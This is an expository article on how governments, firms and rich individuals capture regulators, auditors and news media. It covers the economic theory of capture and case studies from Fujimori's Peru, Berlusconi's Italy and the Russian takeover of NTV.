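# Capture of AI regulators, auditors and media by powerful actors

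## What capture is and when it pays

Capture is a lasting state in which a body that should check a powerful actor serves that actor instead of the public. American scholars first developed the idea to describe federal agencies and the industries they regulate, with the Interstate Commerce Commission and the railways as the favourite example. Economists have since applied it to newspapers and television. An overseer is any regulator, auditor, evaluator or news outlet whose work can expose or restrain someone powerful. A captor is a government, firm or rich individual that gains control of an overseer. The captor usually gets money or more time in office.

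Overseers investigate, report what they find, and in some cases act on it. A food-safety inspector walks through a plant, writes a report and can stop production. An auditor checks a company's accounts against its invoices and bank balances and signs an opinion, but cannot fine anyone. Reporters have even less formal power. They publish what they find, and voters, prosecutors or courts have to act on it.

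Capture can stop a regulator from inspecting, publishing its findings or imposing penalties. A government that wants a quiet regulator can cut the inspectors' travel budget so that they learn nothing. It can instead appoint a loyal director who withholds the reports, or allow publication and make sure that no fine follows. Outsiders can fairly easily notice when a published finding brings no penalty, but missing inspections are hard to notice because they can't readily tell whether the regulator has stopped looking or has found nothing wrong.

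Powerful actors capture overseers using a few methods that recur across countries and decades. They appoint and dismiss the people in charge. They buy the overseer outright, which is possible with a television station but not with a ministry. They pay its owners or staff, or withhold money by cutting its budget or moving government advertising to friendlier papers. They also control information by deciding which documents an examiner sees and which journalist gets the interview. Some arrangements combine several of these methods. For example, a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can withhold the fee or dismiss the auditor.

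### Capture by an industry and capture by a party

In most of the literature the captor is an industry. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, gives the standard definition of capture as a process that directs policy away from the public interest and toward the interests of a regulated industry, and complains that people abuse the term. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, similarly complains that people casually apply the term to almost any dysfunctional government body whose rules happen to suit business.

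A ruling party can also capture a body whose rules should bind the party as well as everyone else, and use it to stay in power. For example, a broadcasting regulator might renew the licences of friendly stations and find technical faults in the applications of hostile ones. This kind of capture is harder to define, because elected governments are supposed to direct much of what agencies do. A newly elected government may tell an environment agency to enforce the law more gently, and changing policy is a large part of what elections are for. There is more reason to suspect capture when an agency's treatment of a case depends, year after year, on who is involved.

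Media capture is the control of news outlets by a government or private interests. It can happen through ownership, money, law or appointments. It has a separate model below because news outlets, unlike regulators, have customers.

### Why an industry can beat its customers

The economics of capture starts with Stigler (1971), who analyzed regulation in terms of supply and demand. Industries and occupations want what the state can give them, and the political process lets relatively small groups get it. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

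ProMarket (2021), a magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains Stigler's reasoning. Producers have a large stake in a rule, so they have good reason to be well informed about it. They then have to act together to lobby, finance campaigns and offer officials jobs after they leave politics. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that a compact group manages this better than a scattered one. In an invented example, a rule raises prices by one dollar a year for each of ten million customers, and the money goes to ten firms. Each firm gains a million dollars a year, which gives it good reason to hire lawyers. No customer will spend an afternoon reading the rule to save a dollar, and any who did could not charge the others for the work. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. His examples included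 occupational licensing and American states' weight limits for trucks.

Stigler's conclusion is too strong, and his method is flawed. He held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects," meaning that whoever gained from a rule is whom its makers meant to serve. But as the economist Roger Noll objected, every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will always find some. The theory also fails to account for some actors. A collection of essays from ProMarket gives Greenpeace and the Sierra Club as examples, and reports that Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's model, concedes the gap. Often a real public concern creates the demand for a rule and special interests then exploit it. A reply to Stigler in ProMarket's anniversary series goes further and argues that what regulators believe about a rule's consequences nearly always matters, so researchers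 should study where regulators get their information and whom they find credible.

Stigler was somewhat vague about how an industry influences officials whom the legislature can watch and discipline. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) explains this influence by the legislature's lack of information. A firm knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress depends on the agency's report. Suppose a utility claims that its service costs 100 to supply when it can do the job for 80 (again, invented figures). An official who proves the lower number takes 20 away from the firm. The firm would therefore give up to 20, in cash or in a well-paid later job, for a report that omits the finding. The official can withhold what she found without forging any evidence.

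A group therefore has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, and Laffont and Tirole measure inefficiency by how much less Congress knows than the industry does. In the longer summary of *The politics of government decision-making*, they contrast this with the supply-and-demand view, in which the group willing to pay the most automatically wins. Congress can defend itself by letting the firm keep only a small part of any saving. The firm then gains less from hiding its costs and from the official's silence about them, but it also has little reason to reduce them.

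*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews this literature with an emphasis on utilities. It begins with Stigler and Peltzman, uses a three-tier model in the spirit of Laffont and Tirole to examine how influence works, and then widens the list of channels to include the revolving door (staff moving between an agency and the firms it oversees), lobbying that works by supplying information, and coercive pressure. Coercion should be treated separately because an official who wants to serve the public may still hold back if a firm can sue her agency or turn politicians against it, and bribes or job offers would not explain her conduct.

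### How to tell capture from influence

Almost anyone who loses a regulatory fight can call the winner a captor. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, try to discipline the accusation. By their definition capture has occurred when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They ask three things of anyone who claims to have found a case:

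- a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could defeat
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

A company that changes a regulator's mind with a good brief has influenced her, but this is not capture if the public is no worse off. A company may also profit from a decision it did nothing to bring about, if it and the regulator simply read the same evidence the same way.

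Carpenter and Moss show how much well-known evidence of capture fails the test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected them to. A century later the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped pressing for changes to the federal cotton dust standard once they met it. He inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier against newcomers. He may be right, but inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking, or public support could equally explain why the rule stayed in place. Carpenter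 and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes until its abolition, the best American candidate for capture, but even in that case there is no firm proof that the airlines' own actions caused the harm.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their high bar will miss real cases. This seems reasonable for research, because scholars had been finding capture everywhere. It is a bigger problem for someone trying to stop a capture in progress, because a competent captor conceals intent. The hardest cases are probably those in which officials come to think like the people they regulate. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit. Li, who did ethnographic research on the digital provisions of trade agreements, puts such cultural processes at the centre of her account.

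Capture also comes in degrees. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, it is weak if the public is still better off with the compromised regulation than with none, and strong if the public would do better to scrap or wholly replace it. They draw the distinction because people who think of capture as all or nothing tend to jump to deregulation as the cure, which can be what the captor wanted. Stigler worried about firms that acquire rules to keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. They suggest that most of the alarm in recent decades has been about this kind. In the conclusion to the same volume, they write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older and more extreme diagnoses.

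The test needs some adjustment when the captor is a ruling party. Carpenter and Moss allow for captors other than industry, such as labour unions, but do not discuss governing parties. In a ProMarket article he wrote alone, Carpenter proposes using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as a benchmark for the public interest. This works reasonably well when the captor is an industry, but a party with a secure majority can first rewrite the statute so that its conduct complies. Equal treatment of the party's allies and opponents on the same facts is a better benchmark in that case, though it takes more work to measure.

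### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the grabbing hand?*, ask when a government that does not censor can still keep bad news out of the press. Their model has *n* news outlets and an incumbent who may be good or bad. If she is bad, the outlets may obtain proof of it, but they cannot invent stories. The incumbent knows what they have and makes each outlet a private offer for its silence, which the outlet accepts or refuses. Voters then see whatever is published and vote. A single report informs every voter, and a bad incumbent then loses office.

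The outcome depends on three quantities. The incumbent values re-election at *r*. The outlets that report the story equally divide an audience gain of *a*. The incumbent spends τ for each unit of benefit that reaches an outlet. The benefit may be cash, as with the bribes to television owners in Peru in the 1990s, or a law that favours another of the owner's businesses.

Each outlet demands *a* to stay silent, the whole gain from publishing the story alone, rather than just its lost share of the audience, *a*/*n*. A single report would ruin the scheme, so the incumbent pays only if she can silence every outlet. An outlet that receives an offer therefore knows that the others will stay silent and that it would gain all of *a* by publishing. The incumbent spends τ*a* on each outlet and *n*τ*a* altogether, so she buys the industry's silence when that total is less than *r*.

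Suppose, with figures that are not in the paper, that office is worth 100 to the incumbent, that an outlet gains 10 by being the only one to run a story, and that the incumbent must spend 2 for every 1 an outlet receives. If ten outlets have ten separate owners, each owner wants 10 to stay silent, which costs the incumbent 20. Silencing all ten would cost 200, twice what office is worth to her, so she does not try and the story comes out. If two owners hold the same ten outlets, each still wants 10, so silencing both costs only 40 and is worth it to her. The break-even point is five owners. (Besley and Prat's *n* counts outlets. Applying it to owners assumes that an owner who sells his silence sells it for every outlet he has.) If outlets had instead settled for the share of the audience gain they would get when all of them ran the story, the total cost would have been 20 in both cases. Having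 many owners therefore protects against capture only because each owner could be the only one to run the story.

The cost factor depends on who owns the outlet. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state-owned media, unless governance like the BBC's keeps the government at a distance, and low for owners with other businesses that a minister can help. For example, until 2003 the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and a car maker can gain a lot from import limits and road building. Widely held private companies should be the hardest to influence. A larger paying audience also makes capture harder, because each outlet would lose more by keeping quiet.

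Having many outlets may protect against capture less than it seems to. In one extension of the model, each outlet chooses how much to spend on reporting, and only those with good reporters can get the difficult stories, so the incumbent has to silence only them. With the figures above, if four newspapers have investigative desks, she pays 80 and can ignore a hundred others that would have printed the story had they known it. In another extension, she offers outlets interviews instead of money to stay quiet, at no cost to herself. This works if an interview is worth more to an outlet than breaking the story alone, even when every other outlet has an interview too. Like paying for silence, this gets harder as the number of outlets grows, because an interview is worth less to each outlet when more of them have one.

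Besley and Prat compare 88 countries. Where the state held a large share of the newspaper market, the chief executive had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 elsewhere. Where the top five papers had more than three quarters of the market, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. Both groups of countries also had worse corruption scores. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and do not read it as causal, which is right, since leaders who stay in office longer also have more time to acquire newspapers.

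Outlets in the model care only about revenue, but real owners and editors also have politics, so a newspaper that opposes the government may refuse any bribe and one that supports it may keep quiet without being paid. An earlier version of the paper included ideology, and Besley and Prat report that polarised media may be more expensive to silence, provided that voters are willing to switch outlets. The model also leaves out foreign broadcasters, which the government cannot influence with money or favours. If one report really did inform every voter, a single foreign station would make domestic bribes pointless. Such stations usually reach only part of the public, which a government can often tolerate.

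Social media can make capture harder or easier. Someone who posts a leaked document may not want revenue, and there are far too many such people to pay. But the model assumes that whatever is published can be verified, and online, voters cannot easily tell real evidence from forgeries. A few companies also decide which posts spread, so a powerful actor may again need to capture only a few owners.

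The model's most important omission is probably the threat, since the incumbent can reward silence but cannot punish reporting. Suppose she can impose a loss of 6 on any outlet that reports, through a tax inspection or a licence refusal, and that making the threat costs her nothing. Breaking the story alone is then worth only 4 to an outlet, so she has to spend 8 to silence each one. Silencing all ten separate owners, who were safe when it would have cost her 200, now costs 80.

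## Peru, 1990–2000: bribing judges, legislators and television owners

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice without a party organisation, won the presidency of Peru in 1990. Inflation exceeded 7,000 percent that year, and the state was fighting a Maoist insurgency, the Shining Path. Fujimori chose Vladimiro Montesinos as his adviser. The army had dishonourably discharged Montesinos on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and he had since worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Montesinos ran the national intelligence service (SIN), and from there he bribed judges, legislators and the owners of television channels.

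Vladimiro Montesinos, President Fujimori's intelligence chief, made the people he bribed sign receipts, which he kept along with written contracts and videotapes of the payments. Almost no other case of capture has such detailed records of how much people were paid. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to study which check on government is the hardest to buy.

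### What the army and the intelligence service contributed

Fujimori used soldiers before Montesinos's recorded bribes began. On 5 April 1992, backed by tanks and thousands of troops, he closed Congress, suspended the constitution and announced a reorganisation of the courts. This was a self-coup, in which an elected leader unlawfully closes or seizes the other branches of government. Luis Iberico, a television journalist, testified in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ivcher-Bronstein v. Peru* (2001) that members of the army then began to monitor and directly censor all the media. A new constitution in 1993 allowed presidents to stand for re-election, and Fujimori won again in 1995.

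The coup gave him power over the judges, and he increased it in 1995 by creating "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss. By 1997, 73 percent of judges were provisional. Fernando Rospigliosi, a journalist whom the authorities had accused of treason, testified that two judges ruled in favour of him and his colleagues, and that each lost their post within a day of publishing the decision.

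Montesinos controlled the army through promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen of them had been his classmates at the military academy and one was his brother-in-law. He reportedly blackmailed other officers with film from a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras. The Ministry of Defence also helped to fund the bribery, passing about $40 million to the SIN between 1992 and 2000. The SIN's own budget was secret, and Congress did not supervise it. The agency tapped the telephones of both enemies and allies, and 25 screens in Montesinos's office showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as the presidential palace and the courts.

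### What he paid

Most of the known payments date from 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term. McMillan and Zoido used transcripts of 66 of his meetings, receipts that a Peruvian journalist gave them, congressional inquiries, and their interviews with prosecutors and former officials. Some of the testimony came from subordinates who were bargaining for shorter sentences. The figures for judges are the least reliable, because many come from a book by a former collaborator of the regime who gave no source for them.

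| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | $250,000 (largely a guess) | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Legislators | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes for a majority in Congress |
| Television channels | $500,000–1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

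Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month in bribes, about five times what all the bribed opposition legislators received together. Smaller channels cost less to bribe. The owner of Channel 13 fired a popular commentator in return for business help and favours in court, and Channel 9 took $50,000 to fire two journalists, including Iberico. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline.

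Montesinos could also bribe people with government favors. Channels 2 and 4 owed a bank about $13 million, so he persuaded the bank's managing director to refinance the debt and in return settled a tax problem for the director. The government raised its advertising spending by 52 percent between 1997 and 1999 and became the country's largest advertiser.

### Why the deals held

In his contract with Channel 2, Montesinos bought full control of the news for $500,000 a month. He could review each day's news programmes before they aired. The channel could not mention candidates for president or Congress, or touch on politics even implicitly, without his written approval. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day, rising to 5 percent after a week. Each month the channel gave him a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) for the same amount. He was to destroy it once the channel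 had done what it promised, and could presumably have used it to get his money back otherwise. He appeared in the contract only as "the Contractor", and he held the sole copy.

No court would have enforced the bribery agreements. Peru's civil code voids contracts against the public interest, and prosecutors later charged some of the people who had taken bribes with illicit association. An agreement could therefore last only if each side gained more from keeping it than from breaking it.

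Paying monthly did much to keep television owners compliant. An owner still owed ten instalments of $500,000 would lose $5 million by broadcasting one forbidden report, whereas an owner paid entirely in advance would lose nothing. Montesinos also haggled, then often paid more than he had offered. He once told an associate that he wasn't going to quibble with a congressman who had rejected five thousand a month and wanted twenty thousand. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he left the people he bribed some profit so that they would want to keep dealing with him.

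Montesinos and the television owners he bribed could also ruin each other. A tape of an owner accepting stacks of cash would end the owner's career and probably send him to prison, but it would also incriminate Montesinos, so he could use it only if the arrangement was already collapsing. Until then, the threat was useful because nobody wanted to cause the collapse. The tapes also protected Montesinos from Fujimori, who could not dismiss him while he held them.

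A judge or congressman who wanted to expose Montesinos needed a news outlet to carry the story, and Montesinos could have the tabloids slander anyone who tried. A channel owner could broadcast the story directly, so Montesinos needed another way to frighten the owners. By the time of the contracts, he had already demonstrated one against Channel 2.

### The removal of Baruch Ivcher

Baruch Ivcher, a naturalised Peruvian born in Israel, owned about 54 percent of Channel 2. In 1996 its investigative programme, *Contrapunto*, began reporting on links between army officers and drug traffickers. Ivcher testified that in January 1997 the prime minister and another politician offered him the equivalent of $19 million to meet them every Friday and decide which investigations would air that Sunday. He declined. That April, *Contrapunto* reported the alleged torture of one army intelligence agent and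 the alleged murder of another, and a week later it reported on Montesinos's very large income.

The government removed him mostly on paper. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out the sequence:

- On 23 May 1997 the armed forces accused Ivcher of defaming them. The same day, the government issued a decree under which it could cancel the nationality of naturalised citizens.
- In June the judiciary's executive committee reorganised the relevant courts. One of the new posts went to Percy Escobar, a judge with several disciplinary sanctions on his record.
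- On 11 July the immigration directorate annulled Ivcher's nationality, on the ground that it could not find his file. Peruvian law allowed only nationals to own a television company.
- On 1 August Escobar suspended Ivcher's rights as majority shareholder and gave provisional control to the minority shareholders, the brothers Samuel and Mendel Winter.
- On 19 September the Winters took over the channel and then barred the *Contrapunto* journalists from the building.

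Peru's government refused to take part in the case, so the court heard only one side, although many of these dates come from official orders and the government gazette. Witnesses described army helicopters flying low over Ivcher's factory for months, and police accompanied Escobar into the station. McMillan and Zoido list Escobar among the bribed judges, with payments of about $10,000. The Winters were the owners who later signed the contract for $500,000 a month.

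Ivcher could refuse because he didn't need the money. His former head of news testified that the channel made a profit every year and that Ivcher paid his taxes, so the government had little leverage over him. The channels that took bribes were heavily in debt. But seizing a healthy company caused the government political trouble. Demonstrators gathered in Lima, the Catholic bishops protested, the US House of Representatives condemned the interference, and in 1999 Fujimori tried to withdraw Peru from the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. McMillan and Zoido conclude that this trouble gave the other owners some bargaining power. But Rospigliosi testified that the case also frightened those owners. They agreed to the prices in the 1999 contracts after watching Ivcher lose his channel, and might otherwise have held out for more.

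### Why television cost most

McMillan and Zoido attribute the gap in price mainly to how many people in each group Montesinos had to buy, and only partly to the owners' wealth. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so Montesinos needed ten more votes for a majority and could choose among 69 opposition members. He bought twelve who changed parties and five who stayed in their own parties as informants, and he could replace any who asked for too much. He also had some power over which judge heard a case in the lower courts, so he could send a sensitive case to a friendly judge. But a single large television channel that he had not bribed could broadcast everything the others were hiding. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what silence was worth to him, much as each outlet in Besley and Prat's model demands as much as it would gain by being the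 only one to publish.

Their second explanation is that television could do the government more harm. A citizen who learns of a government crime has little reason to protest unless she expects many others to join her. To expect that, she has to know that they have heard the news and that they know she has. A national broadcast gives everyone this knowledge at once. About 95 percent of households in Lima had a television set, while the best-selling serious newspaper had roughly 600,000 readers in a country of 28 million.

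McMillan and Zoido put the argument in a simple notation. Let V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of his position, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is the same for the judges. They argue that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

Owning the judges adds something if he already has the media, but without the media he gets nothing from them.

The bribe prices are convincing evidence that television was the hardest check to buy with cash. They are weaker evidence that it was the strongest check, because they reflect only the cooperation the government still had to buy after using coercion and appointments. Because of Fujimori's actions in 1992 and 1995, most Peruvian judges could be dismissed at short notice, and judges in that position will accept small bribes. Montesinos won over the generals largely by promoting them, which required no cash, yet the army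 was clearly not the weakest check.

### The video of September 2000

Montesinos did not buy every news outlet. The newspapers *La República* and *El Comercio* and the magazine *Caretas* kept criticising the government despite libel suits, detentions and death threats. So did Channel N, a cable channel that *El Comercio* owned and that had only tens of thousands of subscribers. Montesinos dismissed such small audiences. "What worries me is Channel 4," he said on one tape, because it reached two million people. He may also have known that he couldn't buy *El Comercio*, a financially sound paper that one family had controlled since 1898.

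In 2000 Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. The tape reached two other congressmen, Fernando Olivera and Luis Iberico, the journalist who had run *Contrapunto* until the takeover. Olivera played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and reminded them that they would fall with him. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe. The big channels then broadcast it too, probably because so many people had already seen or heard of it that there was nothing left to protect by staying silent.

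Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who threatened to release more tapes. Within ten days of the press conference, Montesinos was in Panama. On 19 November, the head of the cabinet told reporters that Fujimori was sending his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo (Conaghan, *Fujimori's Peru*, 2005).

The video set off the government's collapse, but it probably would not have brought down a stronger one. Fujimori had built his popularity on economic recovery, but growth averaged only 1.2 percent a year from 1998 to 2000. International observers had condemned the 2000 election, and protesters were already in the streets. Similar evidence failed to bring down Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, after an opposition politician released secret recordings that same year. On them, Kuchma ordered officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands demonstrated, but Kuchma outlasted the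 protests. McMillan and Zoido point out that Peruvians could watch the bribe change hands, whereas Montesinos had always been able to cast doubt on accusations that appeared only in print. Kuchma's recordings were sound only, and he kept control of television. The two countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered most.

*The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* (Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila, 2019) argues that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules contributed to its end. The Kouri payment fits that argument because Fujimori had kept an elected Congress, his party had failed to win a majority in it even in an election widely regarded as rigged, and Montesinos had to buy the missing votes. Fujimori was out of office two months after the tape aired, although men Montesinos had chosen held every senior command in the armed forces.

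## Italy and Russia: two leaders who controlled television

In Peru, Montesinos had to pay the owners of television channels. Silvio Berlusconi did not need to, because he already owned Italy's three main private channels when he entered politics at the end of 1993. Vladimir Putin won Russia's presidency in March 2000, before the government controlled every national channel. The businessman Vladimir Gusinsky still owned NTV, the only independent one, but about a year later a state-controlled company was running it. Economists have estimated how television changed votes in both countries, which measures its political value more directly than the size of Montesinos's bribes does.

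### How Berlusconi got his channels

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed only local stations. Berlusconi and three publishing groups got round the limit by having formally independent local stations show the same programmes at the same time. According to *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018), Berlusconi launched his network, Canale 5, in 1980. The Constitutional Court held in 1981 that such arrangements were illegal, but he bought two rival networks, Italia 1 and Rete 4, between 1982 and 1984. In October 1984, judges in Turin, Rome and Pescara ordered the confiscation of his transmitters.

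Bettino Craxi, the Socialist prime minister and Berlusconi's political sponsor, overrode them with an emergency decree that lifted the restrictions on national broadcasting. Parliament later turned the decree into law. Berlusconi's company, which became Mediaset, could then invest safely. Its signal reached about half the population in 1985 and 98 percent by the end of 1990.

The business still depended on friendly politicians. In 1992 and 1993 corruption scandals destroyed the coalition that had governed Italy for over a decade, and the successor to the Communist Party looked likely to win the next election. It had long criticised Mediaset's dominance and wanted to reform the industry. Berlusconi said he had not meant to enter politics before then. He founded a party, Forza Italia, in December 1993, and his coalition won the election three months later. It lost in 1996, won in 2001, lost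 in 2006 and won again in 2008.

### RAI and the government of the day

As prime minister, Berlusconi also gained influence over RAI, the public broadcaster. RAI and Mediaset each had three national channels, and together they drew 85 to 90 percent of viewers. Italian law did not keep ministers at a distance from RAI. A parliamentary committee elected seven of the nine members of RAI's council, and the economy ministry chose the other two. The council appointed the director of each channel and news service. Parties divided these posts by quota, a practice Italians call *lottizzazione*, and by custom the opposition kept one channel. In the 2000s the left had RAI 3. RAI 1, the most watched channel, changed its news director twice between 2001 and 2007, each time after a change of government.

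Durante and Knight (2009), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, tested whether the news changed too. They used the Italian communications regulator's records of how long each politician spoke on the news. The data covered six channels over 73 months between January 2001 and September 2007, during which power passed from the left to Berlusconi and back. They counted only speaking time because politicians who speak on air can make their own case, even when a report about them might be hostile.

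Their test compares the government's share of speaking time under left and right governments. If a channel simply favours whoever governs, that share will be the same under both. RAI as a whole came close to this, giving the governing side about two-thirds of the time under both. On Mediaset, the government's share was 34.6 percentage points higher when Berlusconi was in power. Within RAI, it was 12.7 points higher under Berlusconi on RAI 2 and 16.4 points lower on RAI 3, while on RAI 1 it differed by only 3.8 points.

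RAI 1 therefore served whoever held office. This helps incumbents, but a channel that changes sides after every election cannot do much to entrench one party. Mediaset was more useful to Berlusconi because it still favored him when he was in opposition. When he governed, his channels also gave him personally a larger share of the government's airtime, by 40 points on Rete 4, and no RAI channel did this.

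Durante and Knight also measured how far RAI moved. When the left governed, the right's share of speaking time was 19 percentage points higher on Mediaset than on RAI. The gap narrowed by 3.5 points under Berlusconi, so RAI shifted towards Mediaset but remained well to its left. Because the method compares the two networks, it would not detect a move to the right that both made together. It also does not measure tone, and a channel can do a politician a lot of good or harm without letting him speak.

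Viewers noticed RAI's shift and switched channels. Researchers interviewed 3,209 Italians for an election survey after the 2001 vote and 1,882 of them again in 2004. Right-leaning viewers had moved from Canale 5 to RAI 1, and some left-leaning viewers had moved from RAI 1 to RAI 3. Trust in public television rose among the first group and fell among the second. Both kinds of switch exposed people to news further to the left than if they had not switched, because RAI 1 was still to the left of Canale 5. Switching undid part of the effect of RAI's shift, and nearly all of it for one group of viewers. Durante and Knight (2012) report the same partial offset in the journal version of the paper.

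Left-leaning viewers could protect themselves this way only because RAI 3 existed, and it stayed with the left only by custom. A government willing to break the custom could have taken over RAI 3 as well.

### The effect of game shows and films

Mediaset broadcast almost no news in its first decade. In the mid-1980s light entertainment filled 63 percent of its airtime and films another 27 percent, while RAI gave more than half of its airtime to news and educational programmes. Mediaset introduced newscasts only in 1991, when nearly everyone in Italy could receive it. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei used this period without newscasts to study whether entertainment alone had helped Berlusconi.

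The early transmitters mostly served big, prosperous places, so the researchers could not simply compare towns with and without Mediaset in 1985. They obtained the position, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters and used engineering software to calculate the strength of the signal that reached each Italian municipality and the strength it would have had without mountains or other obstacles. They then compared municipalities in the same electoral district and local labour market, holding constant the obstacle-free signal strength, altitude, ruggedness, income and education. The remaining differences in signal strength were largely luck, such as whether a particular ridge blocked the signal. As a check, they looked at the elections from 1976 to 1992 and found that these differences did not predict how towns had voted before Forza Italia existed.

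A television signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote by 0.85 percentage points. The effect stayed between 0.7 and just over 1 point in the next four elections and disappeared in 2013. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) report the same persistence in the published version of the study.

One point is small, but it reflects only a head start of a few years, because the whole country had Mediaset by 1990. Durante and colleagues calculate that without any entertainment television in the 1980s, Forza Italia would have won about 1.5 points less in 1994. That calculation is rough because it treats one standard deviation of signal as three extra years of exposure and assumes that every year adds the same amount. In the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2001, three-quarters of seats went to whoever came first in a district, so small shifts in votes could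 move many seats. Assuming that Forza Italia's extra votes would otherwise have gone to the main rival coalition, the effect gave the right 18 district seats in 1994, 61 in 1996 and 40 in 2001, though the right still lost the 1996 election.

Survey data suggest that the effect was concentrated in the age groups that watched the most television. It was 7.8 points among people who were under ten in 1985 and 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older, with no significant effect on the ages between. The older viewers seem to have grown attached to the channels and then watched Mediaset's pro-Berlusconi news when it began. Those exposed as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less interested in politics. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more receptive to simple populist language, whoever used it. In 2013, when the effect on Forza Italia vanished,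 the Five Star Movement, a new populist party unconnected to Berlusconi, did half a point better in the towns with early access.

If this explanation is right, the owner could not keep the benefit of his programmes to himself. He also probably did not plan the effect, since in 1985 he was not a politician and none of the parties that benefited existed yet. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, reply that the legacy is more cultural than political. They want people concerned about media pluralism to examine the values that entertainment represents, as well as news and talk shows. A regulator measuring politicians' airtime on the news would have found no problem with Mediaset in 1985.

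### The takeover of NTV

Gusinsky's company, Media-Most, controlled NTV, the radio station Ekho Moskvy, a daily newspaper and a news magazine. It was in dispute with Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, over its debts to Gazprom. Unlike Baruch Ivcher's profitable channel in Peru, Media-Most was vulnerable because of its debts, which gave the Russian state a claim on NTV that looked like any other creditor's.

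The pressure began on 11 May 2000, four days after Putin's inauguration, when armed and masked police raided Media-Most's offices in Moscow. In June the authorities arrested Gusinsky on a charge of embezzling state property and held him for three days. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation, reports in *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case* that they released him after he agreed to sell the company.

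Mikhail Lesin, the press minister, brought Gusinsky a document headed Protocol No. 6. According to The Moscow Times' *Gusinsky Ruling Leads to a Slippery Slope*, the state offered to end the criminal case and compensate him if he voluntarily gave up his businesses. Gusinsky signed, prosecutors dropped the charges in July, and he left for Spain. He then refused to complete the sale, saying he had signed under duress. According to CPJ, the Prosecutor General's Office then announced a new investigation.

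Gazprom, a large shareholder in NTV as well as a creditor, finished the takeover in April 2001 by calling a shareholders' meeting that replaced the board and the managers. Many journalists rejected the new management and stayed in the building until security guards took control of it on 14 April.

The state used force in the raid and the arrest, and the guards enforced a change that shareholders had already voted for. The debt claim, the sale agreement and the shareholders' vote all took the form of ordinary business. But the sale agreement is hard to separate from the arrest, because it appealed to Gusinsky mainly as a way to stay out of prison. By using commercial law, the government also avoided openly confiscating a television channel, and officials could describe the affair as a dispute over unpaid loans. In Hungary after 2010, outlets passed to owners friendly to the government mainly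 through purchases.

That description was partly true, which makes the case difficult to judge. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Gusinsky's right to liberty. One ground, in the court's summary of *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), was that national law exempted him from prosecution. According to RFE/RL (2004), the court accepted that the authorities may have had reasonable suspicions about him but found that they had detained him to press him into selling his network. A powerful actor can therefore have a plausible legal case against an owner and still be using it to get control of a channel. The ruling came three years after the change of management. The court awarded Gusinsky 88,000 euros for costs and expenses, but he did not get NTV back.

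### What one independent channel did to a vote

When Russia held a parliamentary election in December 1999, Gusinsky still owned NTV, which reached about three-quarters of the population. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared places that could receive the channel with places that could not. They argue that, after accounting for measurable differences between these places, the signal's reach was a matter of chance. The Italian study used the same logic, but Enikolopov and colleagues also had data on who watched. People who choose an independent channel may already dislike the government, so simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would exaggerate the channel's influence. The researchers therefore used only the differences in viewing that signal strength could explain.

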